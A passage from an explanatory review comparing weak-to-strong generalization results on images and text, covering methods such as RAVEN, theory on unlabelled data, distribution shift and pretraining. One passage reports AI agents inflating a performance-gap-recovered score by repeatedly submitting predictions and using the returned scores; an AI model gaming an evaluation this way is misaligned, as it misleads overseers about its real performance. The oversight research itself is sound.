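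With three supervisors, RAVEN's PGR was 16.1 percent, compared with 10.4 percent for the simple average, the best alternative method. The paper describes this 5.7-point gain as a 55 percent improvement. About 84 percent of the gap between supervisor and ceiling remains. Average accuracy was about 52 percent with RAVEN and 50 percent with the simple average, while the three ceilings average 84 percent. With five or seven supervisors, RAVEN's PGR was 19.3 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for co-supervision by the same number of specialists in particular cameras, hospitals or periods.

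On ImageNet-C, RAVEN's student beat its supervisor on 17 of the 19 kinds of damage, all except frost and glass blur. Most of these gains were too small to count as a reversal of the earlier failures, with PGR below 5 percent for 14 of the 17. With Gaussian noise, for example, the supervisor's accuracy was 4.68 percent and the student's was 4.90 percent.

RAVEN seems to do about as well as one could by picking a single supervisor. When the researchers used true labels to find the best of the three AlexNets for each run and trained a student on its labels alone, average PGR was 15.0 percent, about the same as RAVEN's. The main limitation is that all three AlexNets are bad at classifying the new images.

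In that comparison, students trained on the best supervisor's labels averaged a puzzling 53.18 percent on iWildCam. The ten plain students averaged 46.82 percent with a standard deviation of 1.56, so none of them could have scored above about 51.5 percent. The two sets of students must have come from different runs or settings.

More varied supervisors did not close the gap either. RAVEN's average PGR was 9.7 percent when AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet supervised together, and 10.5 percent with AlexNets trained on separate groups of cameras, hospitals or periods. These supervisors had different accuracies from the original ones, so the PGRs are not strictly comparable. The second setup also produced a much clearer failure than the one on FMoW, with the plain student scoring 48.4 percent on iWildCam, below the supervisors' average of 53.8 percent.

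A version of RAVEN with separate weights for every image did worse than the ordinary one, at 11.7 percent. The researchers suggest that so many weights are hard to optimise. Another possible reason is that separate weights make the shortcut easier than a single weight per supervisor for the whole dataset does. For each image, the loss is lowest when all the weight goes to the supervisor that agrees best with the student, so the labels can shift toward the student's mistakes on each image.

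### What unlabelled images cannot reveal

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that no method can always find the right weights from unlabelled images alone. Their theory covers regression with squared error and students such as linear probes. They give an example with two supervisors and three independent quantities, u, z and v, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student's features capture u and z but not v. The supervisors' labels are

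supervisor 1: 2u + z + v

supervisor 2: −2u + z − v

The true answer could be either ½u + v or −(½u + v). The inputs, the supervisors' labels and the students trained on them are identical in both cases, so a method without true labels cannot distinguish them. But the mean squared errors of supervisors 1 and 2 are 3.25 and 11.25 in the first case, and 11.25 and 3.25 in the second. The best weights for the student are 5/8 and 3/8 in the first case, and 3/8 and 5/8 in the second.

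RAVEN's weights depend only on the images and the supervisors' outputs, so they would also be the same in both worlds. Its success on the three natural shifts must therefore depend on a property of those datasets, most likely that the AlexNets' consensus was reasonably accurate. On another shift, the consensus could be inaccurate without any visible sign.

Li and Cai also show that the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one to learn from. As in the misfit theorem, the part of the supervisor's error that matters is the part the student can reproduce. In another of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. So even a perfect ranking of AlexNets by accuracy might give the wrong weights.

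A small number of true labels can solve the problem. Li and Cai prove that the number of labels needed to choose the weights depends on how many independent differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, and does not grow with the number of features the student uses. There are always fewer such differences than supervisors, so three AlexNets have at most two. A biologist who labelled a modest sample of pictures from the new cameras might therefore help more than a cleverer way of weighting the supervisors.

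### When the mix of images changes

The supervisor's training data may also include every kind of image it later labels, but in different proportions. Liu and colleagues, whose theory of minority groups came up earlier, studied this in the Waterbirds dataset and three others. In BFFHQ, most of the young faces are women and most of the old faces are men. BG-COCO, which they made, mostly shows cats indoors and dogs outdoors. For ImageNet-9, they used pictures whose backgrounds either match the object's class or are random.

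Their theory gives a simple formula in one special case. Suppose the two models represent the groups in completely different ways, weak labels are unlimited and the test contains both groups equally. Then, up to a common factor,

supervisor's error = d + (0.5 − η_ℓ)² · M

student's error = 1 + (η_u − η_ℓ)² · M

where η_ℓ and η_u are again the minority's shares of the supervisor's and the student's training data. M measures how different the groups are, and d is one more than the number of features the supervisor uses to represent them. Take d = 2, M = 20 and a supervisor whose training data was 40 percent minority. If the student's images are also 40 percent minority, its error is 1 and the supervisor's is 2.2. If only 10 percent of the student's images are minority, its error rises to 2.8 and it does worse than its supervisor.

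The experiments used five frozen pretrained networks, including DINOv2 and MAE, in up to 10 supervisor-student pairs. The test sets were balanced. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, adding minority images to the student's training set increased the student's gain in 7 to 10 of the 10 pairs, depending on the dataset.

When the supervisor was trained on unbalanced data, balancing the student's images reduced the gain for 7 to 9 of the ten pairs. The supervisor and the test stayed the same, so the students became less accurate. A likely reason is that a supervisor trained mostly on water birds over water labels many ducks in forests as land birds. More pictures of ducks in forests then mean more wrong labels, and these follow a pattern that the student can learn from the background.

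Liu and colleagues propose a second round of training as a remedy. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they keep only the images on which the student is most confident, between 20 and 100 percent of the total, and retrain it on the weak labels for those images. They also replace the cross-entropy loss with

loss = (1 − qʳ) / r

where q is the student's probability for the weak label and r is a setting between 0 and 1. This loss limits the penalty for rejecting a label. If the student gives the weak label a probability of 0.01, cross-entropy is 4.6, but the new loss with r = 0.7 is about 1.4.

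Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement was between 4 and 12 percent on the four datasets, and accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds rose by 21 percent. The method also beat the auxiliary confidence loss on Waterbirds. Selecting confident images mattered more overall than the new loss, since retraining on all the images lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, while replacing the new loss with cross-entropy lowered it by 0.5 to 3.5.

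With a biased supervisor, the images the student was confident about came almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all had correct labels. The method therefore helps the minority group partly by removing its images from training, because the supervisor mislabels them. RAVEN's warm-up also starts with images whose labels are probably right, but it identifies them by agreement between supervisors instead of the student's confidence.

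The size of these gains may depend on true labels. Liu and colleagues tried up to 14 combinations of retraining settings, and when they needed a validation set, they took it from the balanced, labelled test images.

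## How do the vision results compare with the text results?

Burns and colleagues give nearly the same headline figure for images and text. They put the PGR of their image students "on the order of 50%", and they report that GPT-4 typically recovers about half the gap on text when it trains on labels from a GPT-2-level model. But the detailed text results vary far too much to conclude that weak labels recover about half the gap for any strong model.

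### Text and chess in 2023

Burns and colleagues trained pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spans seven orders of magnitude, on three kinds of task.

The largest group was 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The researchers turned each into yes-or-no questions with a roughly even split of answers, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. Students beat their supervisors almost everywhere. PGR was above 20 percent even for very weak supervisors and rose with the size of both models, often passing 50 percent for the largest students. But for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median was only about 25 percent, so "about half" is a loose summary. The auxiliary confidence loss, which mixes the student's own answers into the labels, raised that median to nearly 80 percent and brought GPT-4 close to the level of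 GPT-3.5.

In the chess task, a model reads the moves of a game and predicts the best next move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40 percent when supervisor and student were close in size. With a given supervisor, larger students recovered less, whereas on the yes-or-no questions they tended to recover more. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Their pretraining had included games by fairly strong players, and the bad labels apparently made them worse.

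The third task was reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. This task is the closest to real supervision because companies use such predictions to train assistants. It also had the worst results. Plain training usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent. The researchers recovered 30 to 40 percent by first training the models on the text of the answers and then stopping when accuracy on true labels peaked, but a real supervisor could not use that stopping rule.

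The two image students, at 57.8 and 41.5 percent, fall inside this range, but almost any positive result would. They look most like the chess students, where the stronger student also recovered a smaller share of its gap. The resemblance is weak because the stronger image student recovers the larger share when the full-training-set ceilings are used.

### Probes and fine-tuned students

The DINO students are linear probes on frozen features, whereas most of the text students were fully fine-tuned. To see whether this matters, Burns and colleagues repeated some of the text experiments with probes. They froze both language models and trained a new linear classifier on each, using the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size as the image experiment. Fine-tuning gave better results, but the probes showed similar trends across model sizes.

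This makes it reasonable to compare the direction of the effect in probed image models and fine-tuned language models, but not its size, because the researchers published accuracy curves for only some of the datasets and no overall PGR for the probes.

Fine-tuning on weak labels can also improve a model's features, which cannot happen when the student is frozen. On a subset of the text tasks, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on weak labels, then trained a probe on the new features with true labels. The probe averaged 78 percent accuracy, compared with 72 percent for a probe on the original features and 82 percent for fine-tuning with true labels. The weak labels made the right answers easier to read from the features, even though many of the labels were wrong.

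A fully fine-tuned ViT-B/8 might benefit from AlexNet's labels in the same way, but it might also copy AlexNet's mistakes more easily, because it would have about 85 million more trainable weights. The AlexNet-to-DINO experiments don't test this, since they all keep the pretrained network frozen.

### A replication with open models

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, repeated the text experiments and reported the results in an undated blog post. The group used Qwen1.5 (0.5 billion parameters) to supervise Llama 3 (8 billion). It scored the models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen "yes" example a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" example.

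The team used 25 datasets, including those of Burns and colleagues. All three models were nearly perfect on four of them, which left no gap to recover. The student beat its supervisor on the other 21. The team trained with the confidence loss by default, so this isn't strictly a replication of plain training.

The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the improvements were uneven, and two standard tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. EleutherAI points out that the loss also had little effect on models of about this size in the original experiments.

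The team's other ideas did not help consistently. In one, they had the student relabel its training data and then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. In another, they removed the 10 percent of labels that a probe disagreed with most.

Their probe results are less encouraging than those of Burns and colleagues. They tried a linear probe (logistic regression) and a vote among the 50 nearest training examples, both on features from the middle of Llama 3. The probes occasionally beat the fine-tuned student but did poorly on many datasets, and some PGRs were so low that the team cut them off the graph.

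Differences in how the supervisors were trained may explain the disagreement. In the probing experiments by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor was a probe on a smaller model. EleutherAI fine-tuned its supervisor, so a Llama 3 probe had to beat a model trained with a more powerful method. If EleutherAI also used the fine-tuned Llama 3 as the ceiling, the limits of probing would lower the PGR and look like a failure of weak supervision. DINO doesn't have this disadvantage against AlexNet, because its ViT-B/8 probe is 18 points more accurate than AlexNet when trained on true labels.

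The nearest-neighbour vote's poor results on text may reflect a real difference between the two kinds of features. Photographs that are close together in DINO's features usually show the same class, whereas questions that are close together in Llama 3's features may share a topic but have opposite answers. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the DINO votes used true labels and the Llama 3 votes used weak ones.

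### Images and text in the same paper

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) allows a closer comparison because the same researchers tested images, Amazon reviews and chatbot preferences. Two pairs of models judge the sentiment of the reviews. One pair is Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the other is Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion.

The preference task uses the same two Qwen models, but the student writes answers to prompts instead of classifying them. The student trains with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The weak model labels which answers are preferred. GPT-4o then judges the student's writing, and the score is the student's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins.

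The table shows plain training without any distribution shift. The last row contains win rates and the others accuracies.

| Task | Supervisor (%) | Student (%) | Ceiling (%) | Gap (points) | PGR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AlexNet to DINO ViT-B/8 | 54.90 | 66.83 | 74.49 | 19.59 | 61.0 |
| Reviews, Llama | 69.74 | 70.23 | 71.33 | 1.59 | 31.0 |
| Reviews, Qwen | 67.71 | 68.61 | 69.42 | 1.71 | 52.6 |
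| Preferences, Qwen | 59.82 | 61.49 | 66.98 | 7.16 | 23.3 |

The PGRs for ImageNet and the Qwen reviews differ by only 8 points, but the ImageNet student gained 11.9 points of accuracy and the Qwen student 0.9. The Qwen student had little to gain because the review supervisors were already close to the ceiling.

With gaps this small, a slight error in accuracy greatly changes the PGR figures for reviews. For the Llama models, a one-point change in accuracy changes PGR by 63 points. If the test set held 10,000 reviews, the standard error of the student's accuracy would be almost half a point, or about 29 points of PGR. The difference between 31 and 52.6 percent could easily be due to chance, especially since the researchers averaged only three runs for each.

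Changing the training method changes the picture again. This table gives PGR in percent for the same four tasks, with dashes where the researchers did not apply a method:

| Method | Supervisors | ImageNet | Reviews, Llama | Reviews, Qwen | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1 | 61.0 | 31.0 | 52.6 | 23.3 |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | 1 | 68.1 | 17.3 | 27.4 | – |
| AdaptConf | 1 | 65.9 | 17.7 | 23.1 | – |
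| Bootstrapping | 1 | 55.4 | 20.0 | 36.0 | – |
| Simple average | 3 | 62.0 | 37.3 | 46.1 | 22.5 |
| Bayesian combination | 3 | −24.0 | −217.9 | −262.8 | 42.0 |
| Learned weighting (RAVEN) | 3 | 66.3 | 44.0 | 72.0 | 52.8 |

The auxiliary confidence loss is the best method with a single supervisor on ImageNet, but it roughly halves PGR on the reviews. The Bayesian combination is by far the worst method in three columns and the second best in the fourth. RAVEN is the only method that beats plain training on all four tasks, but its inventors ran the comparison, and on images they tried many more settings for RAVEN than for plain training.

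The ranking of the methods on the reviews may be mostly noise. With the Llama models, the four methods that use one supervisor are all between 70.02 and 70.23 percent accurate. The confidence loss lowers the student's accuracy by 0.21 percentage points, or about two reviews in a thousand.

The size of the gap could also explain why the confidence loss helps on ImageNet and not on the reviews. In the earlier experiments on text and CIFAR-100, confidence losses helped most when the gap was large, presumably because the supervisor then made more mistakes for the student to correct.

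Results from a larger Qwen student, with 14 billion parameters, only partly support this explanation. The student trained on reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, with a gap of 9.3 points. The confidence loss did little harm but did not help, with a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 48.0 percent, compared with 49.7 percent for plain training.

### Why 50 percent is not a common law

Wrong labels can do less harm when there are more possible answers. On ImageNet, fewer than half of a group of similar photographs can have the right label and it can still be the most common one, because the wrong labels can be spread over many classes. On a yes-or-no task, the wrong labels all give the same answer, so the student learns that answer for any group in which they outnumber the right ones. AlexNet's 56.6 percent accuracy is therefore far better supervision than 56.6 percent on a yes-or-no task, where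 guessing would get 50 percent.

The models are also related to each other in different ways. The GPT-4 family shares one general architecture and one pretraining dataset, while AlexNet and DINO differ in design and in how they learned. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of language models on 15 datasets, and found that the student gained more on tasks where its answers were less like the supervisor's. Their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

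similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two independent models that each answer 70 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of the time. If they actually agree on 79 percent, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.5. The full version uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top answers. If the same pattern holds for images, the image students have an advantage because AlexNet and DINO are so different, which students in a single model family lack.

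Unlike accuracy, a win rate depends on a judge. Goel and colleagues found that language models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One large Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 compared with 41 percent). Win rates judged by GPT-4o may have a similar bias, so a PGR calculated from them could partly measure how much the student writes like GPT-4o.

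Training choices alone can change PGR substantially. On the yes-or-no tasks, Burns and colleagues gained 15 points by stopping when accuracy on true labels peaked instead of training to the end. In an extreme case, Wen and colleagues' AI agents raised PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 without changing the models or the data. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a PGR score each time, so true labels indirectly guided their search.

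Methods do not transfer reliably even from one text task to another. Wen and colleagues took two of the agents' ideas from chat preferences to checking mathematics and computer code. One worked on both, and the other only on mathematics. They also tried one of the most successful ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. Since rankings of methods vary this much within text, a ranking from ImageNet probably would not hold for text.

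Two PGRs near 50 percent could therefore have different causes. A fairer test would turn ImageNet into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a photograph shows the class named beside it, with half the names correct. The experimenter could then pair an image supervisor with a text supervisor that has the same accuracy and the same gap to the ceiling. If the PGRs still matched across many such pairs, that would be some reason to look for a rule that covers both images and text.

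### What carries over

The most consistent result across vision and text is that students beat their supervisors. Without distribution shift, plain students did so on ImageNet, on almost all the text tasks of Burns and colleagues, and in all four rows of the 2025 comparison. EleutherAI's students, trained with the confidence loss, did so on all 21 usable datasets. These experiments cover convnets and transformers, probes and fine-tuning, and several scoring methods.

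Pretraining probably matters in both domains. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of snapshots saved during the pretraining of two open language-model families, Pythia and OLMo. Students built on early snapshots did not beat their supervisors, but those built on later ones did. Success also correlated with how clearly a model represented concepts as directions in its features, a structure that a linear probe can use.

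Their theory describes how this could happen. A direction v* in the space of inputs determines the right answers, and training moves the student's own direction w. When w is close enough to v*,

⟨∇L(w), w − v*⟩ ≥ μ‖w − v*‖² − φ‖w − v*‖

Here L is the loss on the weak labels, μ is the strength of the pull towards the truth, and φ is a limit on how much the supervisor's mistakes distort that pull. The right-hand side is positive when w is farther than φ/μ from v*, so on average training moves the student closer to v* until it is about that distance away. Within that distance, the supervisor's mistakes can cancel the pull.

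The inequality holds only in a region around v*. In many dimensions, a random starting direction is almost at right angles to v* and lies outside this region. A student that starts there learns almost nothing, even from true labels, on the difficult targets the theory covers. Pretraining helps by starting the student inside the region, provided the main pattern in the pretraining data is related to the task.

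DINO's ImageNet features fit this account well, but one image result seems to contradict the claim that pretraining is essential. In Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, students that apparently started with random weights still beat their supervisors, though memorised true labels may have helped. Yao and colleagues also accept that a better architecture or strong regularisation can produce the effect without pretraining, and they limit their claim to language models.

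A direct test on images would be to train probes on AlexNet's labels using snapshots of DINO from different stages of its pretraining. The experimenter would need to report the ceiling for each snapshot, because an early snapshot might do worse than AlexNet even when its probe is trained on true labels.

Distribution shift lowers PGR on both images and reviews, but much less on reviews. The table compares the plain training results from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* when the supervisor labels reviews by familiar reviewers and when it labels reviews by unfamiliar ones.

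| Models | Shift | Supervisor (%) | Student's gain (points) | Gap (points) | PGR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | No | 69.74 | 0.49 | 1.59 | 31.0 |
| Llama | Yes | 68.17 | 0.43 | 3.98 | 10.9 |
| Qwen | No | 67.71 | 0.90 | 1.71 | 52.6 |
| Qwen | Yes | 66.34 | 1.35 | 4.44 | 30.4 |

PGR fell for both pairs, mainly because the gaps widened. The Qwen student even gained more accuracy under shift. The shifted experiments also used more training examples, which may have helped the students and raised their ceilings.

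On text, no plain student fell below its supervisor under distribution shift. Two of these students answered American medical exam questions after their supervisor had trained on Indian ones, and each had a PGR of about 18 percent. On images, plain students fell below their supervisors on FMoW and on 11 of the 19 types of corruption in ImageNet-C.

The shifts differed greatly in severity, so this doesn't establish that language models cope better with unfamiliar data. The review supervisors were only about 1.5 points less accurate with unfamiliar reviewers, while AlexNet's accuracy fell from about 56 percent on clean photographs to about 5 percent on photographs with Gaussian noise.

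The preference results are even harder to interpret. PGR was 23.3 percent when the supervisor had trained on the same kind of preferences (about harmless answers) and 21.8 percent when it had trained on preferences about helpful ones. But the paper lists identical win rates for the weak model in both conditions, and for the strong model too. Different training data would be very unlikely to produce exactly the same scores, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of shift.
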